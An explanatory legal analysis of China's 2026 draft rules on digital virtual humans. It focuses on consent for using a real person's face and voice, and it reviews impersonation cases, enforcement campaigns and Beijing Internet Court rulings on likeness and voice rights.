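# Consent for a real person's likeness and voice under China's 2026 draft rules on digital humans

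## What the draft is and where it stands

A digital virtual human, or digital human, is a computer-made figure that looks like a person and can talk, move or hold a conversation. In China, digital humans host shopping livestreams, perform as pop idols, answer bank customers' questions and direct hospital patients to the right clinic. Some are invented, while others reproduce the face, voice or other traits of a real person (the depicted person), often an actor or influencer and sometimes a shop's employee. The depicted person may have agreed to this or may not know about it.

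On 3 April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (国家互联网信息办公室, or CAC), the national internet regulator, published the Measures for the Administration of Digital Virtual Human Information Services (Draft for Comment) ("the draft"). Li (2026), in *Draft rules to regulate digital human services*, reported that the regulator acted because digital human technology had grown fast in public services, entertainment and marketing, and the authorities worried about fraud, misleading advertising and the impersonation of public figures.

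According to Digital Policy Alert's English summary, *Cyberspace Administration of China opened consultation on draft Administrative Measures*, the draft would require separate consent from any real person whose sensitive personal information is used to model a digital human, generate its image or build its scenes. If the person withdrew consent, the personal information would have to be deleted, and so would the digital human unless the parties had agreed otherwise.

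As of early December 2026, the draft is still a proposal and has no legal force. The two statutes it builds on, the Civil Code and the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), are binding and already regulate much of what the draft covers.

### The legal terms in the consent rule

Article 28 of the PIPL, which took effect in November 2021, defines sensitive personal information as information whose leak or misuse easily harms a person's dignity or endangers their body or property (王, 2022, *敏感个人信息的概念界定与要素判断*). The law's examples include biometric data, medical records, bank accounts, records of a person's movements, and all data on children under 14. A company may handle such information only for a specific purpose and where it has a sufficient need. A digital human that copies someone is made from face scans and voice recordings, so the biometric category is usually the relevant one.

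Separate consent (单独同意) is consent to one particular kind of processing, and a company may not bundle it into its general terms. Ticking a box at the foot of a user agreement does not count. English accounts of the draft tend to confuse separate consent with explicit consent (明确同意), which is a different term in Chinese data law. Li, for example, writes of "explicit consent". In *论个人信息处理中的个人同意*, 程 (2021), the Tsinghua law professor Cheng Xiao treats explicit, separate and written consent as three related but distinct things. A person who explicitly agrees to a bundle of ten uses has not given separate consent to any of them.

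Personality rights are the rights the Civil Code gives people over their own person, including their name, likeness, reputation and privacy. The likeness right (肖像权) lets people control the making, use and publication of identifiable images of themselves. These rights are separate from data protection. 程 argues that consenting to the processing of personal information is a different act from licensing others to exploit one's personality rights commercially. A studio that copies an actor may therefore need both the consent and the licence.

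### What counts as a digital human

中国之声's *网信办拟出台新规 全流程规范数字虚拟人服务* (2026), a state radio report, quotes the draft's definition word for word. A digital human is a virtual figure that exists outside the physical world, made with computer graphics, digital image processing or artificial intelligence and driven by a real person or by computation. It simulates human appearance and has features such as a voice, behaviour, the ability to interact or a personality. Because the list of features uses "or", a figure that only waves and smiles could qualify.

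This wording seems to exclude text-only chatbots, which have no appearance, and humanoid robots, which exist in the physical world. On a literal reading, the draft would also not cover a cloned voice that reads an audiobook, because it has no appearance, even if the voice is plainly a living actor's. The actor would have to rely on the statutes.

The phrase about who drives the figure covers both real people and computation. A real person drives a virtual idol when a singer wears motion-capture equipment and software maps her expressions, movements and speech onto the figure as she performs. Computation drives a digital shop assistant in a retailer's app, with no performer present: a customer asks a question, a language model composes the answer, a speech engine voices it, and software moves the figure's lips to match.

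The person who drives a digital human may not be the person it depicts. Li's account confuses the two when it describes digital humans as either based on real people or generated entirely by algorithms. The Chinese text is about how the figure is driven. *数字虚拟人新规解读和对零售行业的主要影响及合规建议*, a guide for retailers by the lawyer Huang Chunlin, has separate headings for how the figure moves and whether its looks come from a real person or a cartoon. A virtual idol driven by a singer may be a cartoon cat-girl who resembles nobody, while an automated shop assistant may have the exact face of an employee who left last year. The consent rule applies more obviously to the employee, but the singer's voice may be recognisable through the cartoon and raise the question for her too. Huang rates a three-dimensional, interactive figure with a real person's looks and a performer behind it as generally the type with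 the most legal risk.

### Shape, roles and reach

The draft has 27 articles in five chapters, which cover general provisions, the protection of rights, service standards, supervision and legal liability, and supplementary provisions. The definitions are at the end. The consent rule, Article 7, is in the chapter on rights, which also protects likeness, reputation, honour and privacy, and bans offering minors virtual relatives or virtual partners. Much of the rest has little to do with consent. Article 13 would require a prominent label with the words "digital human" (数字人) for as long as the figure is on display, and Article 21 would require some services to file their algorithms with the regulator. Article 24 covers fines.

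Most duties fall on three roles, and a fourth group, the platforms that carry the content, has duties of its own. CTILS's *Analysis of China’s Draft Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026), a lawyer's commentary, translates the definitions:

- A service provider offers digital human services.
- A technical supporter supplies the technology for them.
- A service user uses them to produce, reproduce or publish information.

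Suppose a shoe brand wants a digital livestream host with an actress's face. It hires the host from a company that builds and runs digital humans, that company licenses its speech engine from another firm, and the stream goes out on the video app Douyin. The company supplying the host is the service provider, the speech-engine firm is the technical supporter, the brand is the service user, and Douyin is the platform. The actress is the depicted person, whom the chapter on rights is meant to protect.

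Shoppers who watch the stream are not "service users" in the draft's sense either, and this confuses readers of English summaries. According to Digital Policy Alert's summary, "users" have the right to withdraw consent. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), a commentary from the law firm Han Kun, assigns that right to the natural person whose information was used to create the figure.

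Commentators disagree about where the draft's definitions divide providers from service users. According to 黄, a brand is a service user most of the time, though a retailer can also be a provider. CTILS classes businesses that deploy digital customer-service staff as providers. Lawyers could therefore disagree about a shop that runs a digital assistant in its own app. As 段 and colleagues point out, service users would share the provider's duties to disclose the figure's identity, review content and respond to emergencies, so the classification matters less than it might seem.

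The draft deliberately spreads responsibility across these roles. Yu Xun, a law professor in Shanghai, told state radio that responsibility used to rest with a few large platforms and suppliers, but cheap AI tools now let ordinary people create and publish digital humans. The objection in CTILS is that the duties are too similar across the roles, so a person with a private creative project could face much the same demands as a commercial operator. Both points seem right. A rule that left out service users would miss many of the people who choose whose face to copy, but most of them have no compliance department.

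The draft covers organisations and individuals that use digital humans to provide internet information services to the public in mainland China. It would seem not to cover a training video that a company shows only to its own staff, though the PIPL would still govern the face scan used to make the video. Whether the draft covers providers abroad is less clear. An earlier CAC draft on human-like AI services also referred to serving the public within China, and 贾 and 龙 (2026), in *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评*, thought that wording could cover services offered from outside the country. This draft could be read the same way.

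### Which rules bind today

China has no statute devoted to AI. Regulators write measures for particular products and base them on general laws. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) lists a series of these measures since 2022. Four kinds of document matter for a depicted person.

| Kind of document | Who issues it | Example | Does it bind today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | The national legislature | Civil Code, PIPL | Yes |
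| Regulator's measure | The CAC, often with other ministries | Deep synthesis rules of 2022 | Yes, for the services it covers |
| Court guidelines | The Supreme People's Court | Guidelines of 7 September 2026 on AI disputes | They steer judges in applying the statutes |
| Draft open for comment | The CAC | The draft on digital humans | No |

A measure ranks below a statute and below the regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet. Under the Legislation Law, a ministry's measure may not reduce people's rights or add to their duties without a basis in one of those higher sources. This helps explain why so much of the draft restates existing law. A law firm's note on Mondaq describes the draft as extending current rules on synthetic media, personal information and online services to digital avatars. This description fits the consent rule in particular, since the PIPL already requires separate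 consent for sensitive personal information.

While the draft is pending, digital humans are already subject to China's binding deep synthesis rules, which govern synthetic media and cover the generation of virtual figures. The official text, 国家互联网信息办公室's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), opens with an order number and the names of the heads of three government bodies. It states that the CAC adopted the rules at a meeting on 3 November 2022 and that they would take effect on 10 January 2023. The draft on digital humans has no order number, named officials, adoption record or effective date. Han Kun's *新法规目录* (2026), the law firm's list of new rules for April, gives only a publication date for the draft and no effective date.

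A second binding measure overlaps with the draft. On 10 April 2026 five departments issued interim measures on human-like AI services, and 郭 (2026) reported in *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* that they took effect on 15 July. They apply to services that simulate a human personality and sustain an emotional interaction with the user. They probably already apply to a companion app whose digital human has a film star's face, but they do not apply to a digital human that only answers questions about refunds. 段 and colleagues distinguish the interim measures, which concern how the machine treats its user, from the draft, which concerns whose identity the machine appears under.

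The legal status of the court guidelines is less clear. The Supreme People's Court can issue formal judicial interpretations, which bind the lower courts, but the September document's name suggests that it is ordinary guidance. If so, it is meant to help judges interpret the Civil Code and the PIPL in cases involving a cloned face or voice. It would not create a new duty for studios, but a studio that ignored it would be taking an unwise risk if it were sued.

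Commentary on the draft can obscure its legal status. Huang's guide sets out what companies "should" do under Article 7 or Article 13 in much the same tone as it uses for laws in force. That is sensible advice for a retailer planning a year ahead, but nobody can breach Article 7 while it is still a draft.

### How far the draft has got

The CAC took comments from 3 April to 6 May 2026. Digital Policy Alert then changed the draft's status to "processing consultation". On 5 August, in *构建良性治理生态，促进数字虚拟人技术发展应用* (陈, 2026), Nankai University law professor Chen Bing was still calling for the measures to take effect as soon as possible and for detailed lists of responsibilities and penalties. No final or revised text appears to have followed by early December.

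The draft on digital humans has gone eight months without a final text, which is not unprecedented for the CAC. The regulator released the deep synthesis rules for comment in January 2022, in the version that DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2022) translates, and issued the final rules about ten months later. The measures on human-like AI went much faster. 国家互联网信息办公室 (2025) opened that consultation on 27 December 2025, and the final text came out in a little over three months. The draft on digital humans has already waited more than twice that long. Because there are only two cases to compare, and they took such different lengths of time, the wait alone is weak evidence either way on whether the CAC still means to adopt the draft.

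The text may also change. In July 2026 the CAC put a different draft, on internet information services in general, out for a second round of comments after revising it to reflect the amended Cybersecurity Law and public feedback (国家互联网信息办公室, 2026). The measures on human-like AI also changed between draft and adoption. The draft's scope clause covered emotional interaction with people in general, but the final version covers only continuing emotional interaction and expressly excludes customer service, question-answering, work assistants and similar tools that do not involve it. The definition of a digital human could narrow similarly. A company writing its consent forms now would do better to base them on the PIPL and the Civil Code than on the digital-human draft's article numbers.

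## The impersonation cases behind the consent rule

Chinese celebrities were finding unauthorised copies of themselves online well over a year before the CAC published its draft. In December 2024 the messaging app WeChat shut down 209 accounts that it accused of using AI to imitate well-known people in marketing, and removed 532 pieces of content, according to TechNode's *WeChat bans 209 accounts allegedly using AI to impersonate public figures* (2024). The copying has since grown and spread from advertisements to drama series. Some lawyers and journalists treat these cases as the reason for the consent rule, but several of the most notorious happened after the draft came out, and in others a duty to ask for consent would probably have changed little.

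### Celebrities cloned to sell goods

By April 2025 the actress Wen Zhengrong (温峥嵘) had discovered several simultaneous livestreams that appeared to show her selling products. AI had generated some of them, while others replayed or relayed her real broadcasts. In an interview quoted in 凤凰周刊's *多位名人遭AI假冒带货，演员吴越：你骗了多少人的钱？* (2026), she recalled that her make-up and the products differed between streams, but her words were the same. When she entered one stream to challenge the seller, the account blocked her within seconds. She said she now found it hard to prove her identity.

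Wen's team once reported 50 fake accounts in one day, and some came back in a new form after the platform removed them, according to 吕's *吴越发声明、账号连夜更名* (2026). In November 2025 Li Liang, a vice-president at Douyin, said the platform had penalised more than 11,000 accounts and removed thousands of infringing items since October. KrASIA's *Douyin cracks down on AI imposters* (2025) linked the crackdown to the reports about Wen. None of this coverage mentions a fine or a judgment against the people who ran the streams.

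Sellers have copied executives, athletes and doctors too. In the first quarter of 2025, Douyin saw a surge of accounts that imitated the voice and appearance of Yu Donglai (于东来), the founder of a supermarket chain. By September it had banned more than 1,000 of them and passed evidence to regulators, according to Deep News' *TikTok Bans Over 1,000 Accounts in Crackdown on AI Impersonators* (2025). Regulators in Quanzhou fined one company 150,000 yuan and confiscated its illegal gains, according to the OECD's *Douyin Bans Over 1,000 AI-Generated Fake Accounts Impersonating Yu Donglai* (2025), a short machine-written summary in a database of AI incidents. Other sellers cloned the voice of the Olympic diver Quan Hongchan (全红婵) to promote free-range eggs, and put the face of the physician Zhang Wenhong (张文宏) into late-night livestreams for protein bars, according to *AI换脸明星带货泛滥，维权难点到底在哪？* (2026)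 from 央视网, the state broadcaster's website.

A Beijing company generated a video in which Li Zimeng (李梓萌), a presenter on state television, promoted fish oil with false medical claims. Customers, rather than Li, exposed the false advertisement by complaining, and the authorities then investigated and imposed administrative penalties, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Fake TV Host Used in Deceptive Health Product Ads in Beijing* (2025). It lists the case as the city's first AI-related case of false advertising but doesn't give the amount of the penalties. The company broke advertising law, and would have done so even with Li's consent, because the medical claims were false.

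The case with the fullest sales figures came in October 2026, six months after the draft. An account on WeChat's video service, 花姐美肤日记 ("Sister Hua's skincare diary"), used a clone of the actress Wu Yue (吴越) to sell a skincare product. In the video, her cloned voice claimed that she had approached the maker herself and that pregnant women could use the product. Wu's screenshots showed 16,492 sets sold, which CCTV.com (央视网) valued at more than 1.3 million yuan. Those figures cover all sales of the product, so the clone may not account for all of them. The same screenshots showed the livestream's own sales as 6,732 over the previous 30 days.

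Wu had complained to the platform, but it responded so slowly that she went public at three in the morning on 18 October. The video disappeared soon afterwards. The account had a new name within hours, and the platform permanently banned it within a week, when people were still asking who had run it. Wu said she would take legal action. The video had carried a notice that it contained AI-generated content, as Chinese rules have required since September 2025, and CCTV.com (央视网) complained that infringers now use such labels as a defence.

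Police have occasionally punished individuals. In Datong, they detained a man surnamed Xing who had made a digital human of Cheng Li-wun, the chair of Taiwan's Kuomintang party, and used it to sell goods in livestreams, according to the OECD's *Unauthorized Use of AI-Generated Celebrity Likeness in Livestream Sales Leads to Detention* (2026). The detention was administrative, so police could order it without a criminal trial.

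Clones have become cheap to make. At one Beijing AI company, reporters from 央视网 watched a technician upload a portrait and a product photo and type a short description. About five minutes later, the software produced a complete advertisement with speech and music. That company restricts requests for celebrities, and such requests are not allowed on the main Chinese video models. But buyers can go to online shops, some of which charge 200 yuan for a celebrity video and do not ask what it is for, according to 华夏时报's *200元就能定制名人视频，央视起底AI仿冒名人带货* (2026). One seller told reporters that the shop only made the videos and was not concerned with the legal risk.

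Judges at Beijing's Haidian court reviewed published judgments on AI infringement from January 2024 to June 2026. Nearly 80 per cent of the cases were about the likeness right, and most of the claimants were models, actors, influencers and other public figures. Ordinary people are probably copied more often than these cases suggest. They have no fans to alert them and less money for a lawsuit.

### Fraud by video call

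Video-call fraud usually uses the cloned face or voice of someone the victim knows and trusts, whereas a cloned celebrity in a livestream addresses thousands of strangers. The best-known case happened in Hong Kong, where the draft would not apply. Hong Kong police disclosed in February 2024 that an employee of a multinational firm, later identified as the engineering company Arup, had transferred about HK$200 million after a video meeting in which the chief financial officer and the other colleagues on screen were deepfakes.

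Mainland officials also worry about this danger. Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026) introduces the Supreme People's Court guidelines with the example of a familiar face on a video call that may be fake, and says a few photographs or a short voice recording can be enough to make a convincing replica. But it cites no case of such fraud, so it is better evidence of official concern than of how often the fraud happens.

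吕 describes a slower kind of deception aimed at older people. Accounts known as "AI霸总" (roughly, "AI tycoons") use synthetic characters and affectionate scripts to win viewers' trust, then sell them goods or persuade them to transfer money. This can work whether or not the character's face is stolen from a real person.

A separate provision in the draft, closer to this problem than the consent rule, would forbid using digital humans to get past face recognition, voice recognition or other identity checks. That would help protect a bank's login system, but not an employee fooled by a fake of the boss's face.

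### Faces and voices taken for AI dramas

AI short dramas are series of very short episodes, made mostly for phones. An image model can invent any number of faces, but Lin Xi, who runs a studio, says in *AI短剧何以“一张脸演百剧”？* (北京日报, 2026) that the difficulty is keeping a face the same. A heroine may have round eyes at the start of an episode and narrow ones by the end. Studios therefore give the model a fixed reference, called a visual anchor. The quickest way to get one is to steal a real person's face, using photographs of an actor, influencer or stranger from several angles.

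In late March 2026, fans told the model Qihai (七海) that she appeared to be in *Peach Blossom Hairpin* (《桃花簪》), an AI drama she had never worked on. The character with her face was a villain who beat women and abused animals, and its look closely matched a video she had published in 2024. She and others who said the series had taken their faces complained publicly. Hongguo, the ByteDance platform that carried the series, conducted a 72-hour review. The producer could not show that it had used the material lawfully, so Hongguo removed the whole series and barred the producer from uploading anything new for 15 days, according to TechNode's *ByteDance short drama platform responds to AI face theft claims* (2026). Qihai also sued, and the court had not ruled by late November.

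By June she was seeing a different kind of copy in advertisements for AI dramas on several platforms. The women in them had her proportions and even her mole, but with small differences. Chinese media call this face blending (融脸). In an ordinary face swap, software lays one existing face over another, and the victim can compare the result with a photograph. In blending, a generative model combines features learned from many people into a new face, which may resemble several of them a little. 央广网's *AI短剧频频被指“融脸”* (2026) explains that the victim then has no single source image to point to.

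Qihai suspects that the producer fed her pictures into an AI model and that the main Chinese models have kept her face. She fears that anyone who asks them for a human model with a mole could get another version of her. Nobody appears to have proved this, and some lookalikes may have more innocent explanations. An expert quoted by 北京日报 said that image models learn mostly from regular, attractive faces and that producers pick the most conventional results, so the characters tend towards an average attractive face. That explains a matching mole less well, though a user could have asked for one.

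In July 2026 viewers of another series complained that a character's face and voice kept changing into those of the actress Yu Shuxin (虞书欣). Hongguo said it had dealt with the content under its rules. In another dispute, a Beijing actress reported that the lead in an AI drama closely matched her portrait photographs, and the producer denied it and sued her, according to 华龙网's *北漂女演员身陷AI融脸"罗生门"* (2026). People who publicly say they recognise themselves in a blended face therefore risk being sued.

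Voice actors have tried to refuse in advance. In March 2026 more than 20 actors from one well-known dubbing company issued a joint statement against AI "voice theft". They forbade any person, organisation or platform to collect their voices for AI training or voice synthesis without authorisation, or to generate audio or video that closely resembled their voices. Other prominent voice actors then issued their own statements, according to *为数字角色“建档”破解商业化监管溯源难题* (孙, 2026). The Civil Code already protects voices by reference to the rules on likeness, so the joint statement created no new right. In practice, it probably prevents studios from saying they assumed these actors would not mind.

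Hongguo's own figures suggest how common the problem is. China Daily's *AI misusers must face harsher music* (2026) reported in early April that the platform had dealt with 670 short dramas after a review of misused AI material. *下架4万部，撞脸明星的AI短剧攻防战* (市象, 2026) reported that the total since April had reached 43,992 works by October. That total covers works the platform blocked, removed or sent back for changes over suspected likeness problems, so it is not a count of proven thefts. In August Hongguo gave producers a free tool to check their material before release, which has stopped more than 90,000 items.

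Licensing a face costs little compared with these risks. 北京日报 found that recruiters offer members of the public about 200 yuan for a year's use of their face, and actors or models 800 to 1,000 yuan per drama. A producer told 市象 that a typical realistic AI drama costs 30,000 to 50,000 yuan to make. He said licensing faces had saved his team money because it spent less on fixing accidental resemblances to stars. Studios that steal faces therefore save little. Some may want the attention a star's face brings, or may not expect anyone to notice.

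### The CAC's enforcement campaigns

The CAC was acting against AI impersonation months before it published the draft. In November 2025 it announced a clean-up of accounts that used AI to imitate public figures in livestream marketing and named some of them, including "Nana's Good Things Alliance", according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration removed over 8’700 illegal items*. A year later it announced another action against the same practice in *网信部门从严查处利用AI技术假冒仿冒公众人物问题* (2026), a notice on its official WeChat account, 网信中国.

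Two larger campaigns in between targeted more than impersonation. TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI generated content* (2026) describes a campaign that was mainly about missing labels, with impersonation as one of several violations. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) describes one that also covered false information, violent or vulgar content and harm to minors.

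| Announced | Main target | Items removed | Accounts penalised | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 November 2025 | Impersonation in livestream marketing | Over 8,700 | Over 11,000 | Digital Policy Alert |
| February 2026 | Unlabelled AI content | Over 543,000 | 13,421 | TechNode |
| 2 September 2026 | AI misuse in general | Over 5.61 million | Over 49,000 | Xinhua |
| 6 November 2026 | Impersonation of public figures | Over 47,000 | 3,961 | 网信中国 |

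These numbers don't establish a trend in impersonation. The millions of items in September include material that didn't copy anyone. Douyin's 11,000 accounts and the CAC's 11,000, announced a week apart in November 2025, may well be mostly the same accounts. The two campaigns aimed only at impersonation are easier to compare, but the number of items rose in 2026 while the number of accounts fell.

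The November 2026 notice describes accounts that used AI copies of celebrities, or pictures of their relatives, to sell goods. Others falsely claimed that a public figure had Alzheimer's disease, told life stories in a celebrity's name to attract followers, or showed famous people in vulgar dances. The notice mentions action against the accounts, but doesn't mention anyone behind them being fined or prosecuted.

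### Did these cases prompt the draft?

The CAC does not name any case in its reported statements about the draft. Its stated aim is to promote the healthy development and standardised use of digital human services (Tang, 2026, *Digital Human Information Services Regulated*). The official concerns that Li reported do include the impersonation of public figures. In a commentary on the draft, Du Cuilan, deputy director of the national computer emergency centre, called digital humans "highly deceptive and realistic" and warned in general terms of rumours, incitement to crime and manipulated spending.

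Other sources link the draft to impersonation more directly. The lawyer's commentary from CTILS describes the draft as a response to the use of AI to infringe personality rights. Biometric Update's *China’s draft rules on AI ‘virtual humans’ target biometric deepfakes* says the consent clause clearly targets deepfakes. Neither offers evidence beyond the fact that the draft's text addresses the problem. Biometric Update also equates digital humans with chatbots such as ChatGPT, which makes it a less reliable guide to what the drafters meant.

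段 and colleagues instead explain the draft as part of a series of rules on AI that resembles people, between the measures on emotional interaction and the standards for humanoid robots. On this reading, the regulator was filling a gap in a plan and might have written similar rules even if nobody had digitally cloned Wen Zhengrong. The experts state radio interviewed about the draft discussed violations of likeness and voice, but one was more worried about children who form attachments to virtual partners.

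The Wu Yue, Yu Shuxin and Datong cases can't have prompted the consent rule, because they all came after 3 April 2026. Qihai's complaint and the voice actors' statement came in March, probably too late to have shaped the text. The same is probably true of a cluster of scams that month, which used the faces and voices of the actors Yang Zi (杨紫), Wang Jinsong (王劲松) and others and led to public calls for regulation, according to the OECD's *AI Deepfake Scams Target Chinese Celebrities, Prompt Calls for Regulation* (2026). That leaves the 2025 cases, above all those of the cloned livestream sellers, as the likelier causes.

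The strongest evidence for a link is the CAC's campaign of November 2025, which shows that the regulator regarded cloned celebrities as a problem of misleading advertising and infringed rights almost five months before the draft. But new e-commerce rules, due to take effect in February 2026, already dealt with that problem more directly. They forbade merchants to use AI to impersonate others in commercial promotions, according to Marketing-Interactive's *China unveils guidelines targeting AI livestreaming and unfair eCommerce practices*. The impersonation cases were probably one of several reasons for the draft as a whole. They are a weaker explanation for the consent rule, because the PIPL already required separate consent before any of them happened.

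### Clones that a consent rule would miss

Fraudsters will not ask for consent. Whoever staged the Arup meeting was already committing a serious crime, so a duty to get the finance chief's consent would not have deterred them. Nor would it deter anonymous sellers who can rename an account overnight. The rule matters for these sellers only if someone finds them, and the Wu Yue case suggests that finding them is difficult.

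The rule also doesn't apply where no real person has been copied. In 2026, Chinese video platforms filled with clips of poor, suffering boys, all called Xiaohai (小海), whose sad stories persuaded viewers to buy goods even though the clips carried AI labels. If the boys are invented, the seller had nobody to ask for consent. The rule doesn't cover a replayed recording of Wen's real broadcast either, because nobody has built a digital human, so she would have to rely on existing law.

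The consent rule is harder to apply to blended faces, because a producer who types a description into a public model may not know that the result resembles anyone, and so may not know whom to ask. The producer who spoke to 市象 said that even when his team used licensed faces, a single frame that looked like a star could trigger a warning. The company that trained the model knows more about where the faces came from, but it did not make the drama. In 孙's article, the lawyer Wang Jun warns that random generation is not automatically an excuse if the public can connect the character with a particular person.

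The rule is more likely to work on businesses that can be identified and located and that have something to lose. These include drama studios, companies that sell digital humans, and perhaps the shops that make celebrity videos to order, since they have to advertise to find customers. Hongguo asked the producer of *Peach Blossom Hairpin* for proof of lawful use, and the producer had none, so Hongguo did not have to trace how Qihai's face had got into the series.

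## Deciding whether a digital human depicts a real person

Before anyone asks for consent, they need to know whether there is a person to ask. Two questions decide this under current law:

1. Can people recognise a real person in the finished figure? If so, the Civil Code's rules on likeness and voice apply.
2. Did anyone use a real person's photographs, scans or recordings to make it? If so, the PIPL can apply, even if nobody would recognise that person in the result.

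The maker of a digital human probably needs permission if the figure uses a real person's data or recognisably resembles a real person, though the kind of permission differs. Usually a figure does both or neither. For example, a company that scans an actress to sell a digital copy of her uses her data and produces a recognisable figure. The difficult cases are figures that use a person's data without resembling them, and figures that resemble a person whose data nobody used.

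### What the Civil Code counts as a likeness

Article 1018 of the Civil Code defines a likeness as the external image by which people can identify a specific natural person (特定自然人可以被识别的外部形象), recorded on some medium through video, sculpture, painting or other means. The definition doesn't mention the face or require a photograph, so a three-dimensional model of an actress is a likeness if people can tell who it is.

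The Beijing Internet Court, which hears online disputes in the capital, has applied this definition to AI several times. It summarised eight of its AI cases in *涉人工智能典型案例* (10 September 2025). In one, the court explained that the face is the core of a likeness, but that a distinctive body part, a voice or a highly recognisable movement can also count if it corresponds to a particular person.

The definition doesn't specify who must recognise the person, and the court has accepted quite a small audience. In one case, a member of a WeChat group for photographers ran another member's profile picture through an AI app. The app produced an anime-style picture of her in revealing clothes, and he posted it to the group. The court found that the face shape, pose and styling closely matched her photograph, and that the group's members could recognise her from those features and the conversation around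 the picture. It therefore held that he had infringed her likeness right. By the same reasoning, a shop employee could probably complain about a digital assistant that resembled them, even if only colleagues and regular customers would recognise them in it.

A name can make a figure identifiable even when the picture alone leaves doubt. In one case from the court's collection, users of a bookkeeping app could create AI "companions", and many chose the same celebrity. They uploaded the celebrity's pictures, and the app used their material to make the character talk like a partner or relative. The court treated this as a use of the celebrity's whole public persona, made up of name, likeness and character traits. Han Kun, in a guide to personality rights and digital humans, adds that a figure's name may itself infringe someone's name right if it confuses people about identity. Stage names and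 online names have similar protection if they are fairly well known and someone else's use would mislead the public.

Under Article 1023, courts protect a person's voice by applying the likeness provisions by analogy (参照适用). The Code does not list a separate "voice right", and the Beijing court usually refers to a person's interests in their voice (声音权益). Applying the analogy raises a practical problem because people recognise a voice differently from a face, and the court had to address this in 2024.

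### The voice actor's case

A voice actor surnamed Yin (殷) discovered that works made with her voice were circulating on several well-known apps. She traced the voice to a text-to-speech product on an AI company's platform. She sued that company and four others in the chain that had brought her voice to the platform.

A cultural media company hired Yin to make sound recordings and owned the copyright in them. It later gave the recordings to a software company, which used one of them to build the text-to-speech product.

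| Company | What it did | What the court ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Media company | Commissioned the recordings and passed them on | Pay damages |
| Software company | Built the synthetic voice and sold it | Apologise in writing and pay damages |
| Cloud company | Ran the service on which the software company sold the voice | Nothing |
| Technology company | Bought the voice for the AI company | Nothing |
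| AI company | Offered the voice, unaltered, on its own platform | Apologise in writing, but pay no damages |

The media company and the software company argued that the data agreement they had signed covering the recordings gave them a valid licence. The court rejected this because copyright in a recording does not include the right to let others make an AI version of the voice in it. The media company had therefore licensed a right it did not own, and Yin had never given informed consent.

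The court reasoned that voiceprint, timbre and frequency make each person's voice distinctive and stable, so people who have heard it repeatedly or over a long time can tell whose it is. It considered a synthetic voice identifiable if the general public, or the public in the relevant field, can connect it with the person by its timbre, intonation and manner of speaking. Including the relevant field made the test much easier for someone like Yin to meet. Few people could name a voice actor from a sentence of speech, but dubbing fans and casting directors might do so at once.

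The judges examined the product in court and found that it closely matched Yin's timbre, intonation and manner of speaking. They also relied on the fact that the software company had built it using only her voice. They concluded that ordinary listeners could identify Yin from the voice.

The media company and the software company had to pay Yin 250,000 yuan. In setting the sum, the court considered the circumstances of the infringement, the market value of similar products and the number of plays. It found the other three companies not at fault, so they paid no damages.

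According to Xinhua, the ruling came in April 2024 and was China's first on infringement by an AI-generated voice. Nobody appealed, and the Supreme People's Court later made it a model case for the Civil Code's fifth anniversary. Chinese judgments do not bind other courts as common-law precedents do, so another Chinese court could still apply a stricter test. That seems unlikely now, because the top court's guidelines of September 2026 also forbid recognisable copies of people's voices without consent.

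The Beijing court used the same test in a case about books on family education. The seller's promotional videos combined footage of a well-known educator with a synthetic voice closely resembling the educator's. The court found that the educator's reputation in that field and the subject of the books made viewers more likely to connect the voice with the educator. It was enough that listeners within a certain range could match the voice to one person. A cloned voice that is identifiable in an advertisement for parenting books may therefore be harder to recognise in one for an unrelated product, such as tyres.

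### The face-swap templates

The court's other important case concerned a video blogger surnamed Liao (廖), who made short videos in a historical Chinese style and had a large following. A company turned a series of these videos into templates for a face-swapping app without permission. Paying members could use all the app's face-swapping functions. The company had replaced Liao's face in the templates with other faces, but the make-up, hairstyle, clothes, movements, lighting and camera cuts still matched the originals.

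Liao made two claims against the company, for infringing the likeness right and for misusing personal information. The company answered that its videos came from a lawful source and did not show Liao's face, and that it had not processed Liao's information because an outside firm had supplied the face-swapping technology.

The court rejected the likeness claim. It held that make-up, hairstyle, clothing, lighting and camera cuts can be separated from a particular person, unlike inborn features. People who watched a template would identify the person whose face was now in it, not Liao. The court added that the company had not used the templates to mock, deface or forge Liao's likeness.

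The claim about personal information succeeded. To make a template, the company had to collect videos of Liao's face. An algorithm then fused the features of a new photograph with some of the facial features and expressions in the original video. The court treated this as collecting, using and analysing Liao's personal information, which the company had no consent to do. The company had to apologise in writing and pay compensation for mental distress. The court left any claim over the creative work in the videos to whoever held the rights in them.

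The two claims came out differently because the likeness right protects against the use of a recognisable image, while data protection covers how the company made the template. The company had already processed Liao's face by the time it disappeared from the video. A studio that scans an employee and then alters the digital human until nobody recognises the employee might likewise not need a licence for the employee's likeness, but it would still need a lawful basis for using the scan. The court's summary does not classify Liao's facial information as sensitive, so the case is weaker authority on whether the company needed separate consent or only ordinary consent.

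The ruling on likeness is more open to argument. The court accepted that a highly recognisable movement can identify someone and found that the movements in the templates matched Liao's, but it didn't explain in its summary why they weren't distinctive enough. A dancer with a famous routine might have a stronger claim than Liao. Chen Bing, the Nankai University law professor, seems to take a broader view than the court. He lists a person's mannerisms, along with their face and voice, among the things makers of digital humans may not copy without authorisation.

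### Article 8 of the draft

Article 7 of the draft, the consent rule, covers the material used to create a digital human. Article 8 applies to the finished figure and would restrict digital humans that resemble a specific person. The main uncertainty is how close the resemblance must be.

光明日报's *数字虚拟人治理有了可行性前瞻性方案* (2026), a report in a national newspaper, paraphrases the threshold in Article 8 as 足以识别特定自然人身份, or "enough to identify a specific natural person". Tang and Mondaq also describe the draft in terms of identifiable traits. Huang uses a different threshold, "highly similar" (高度近似), in advising retailers when to get an artist's authorisation, but he doesn't present it as the wording of Article 8.

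A similarity threshold and an identifiability threshold would cover different digital humans. Software can score how similar two faces are without anyone knowing whose they are, but identification depends on an audience that knows the person. A digital human could closely resemble a farmer whom no viewer would recognize, while a rough caricature of a film star could have a low similarity score and still be easy to recognize. Members of the photographers' group knew who the anime picture depicted, although it looked nothing like a photograph.

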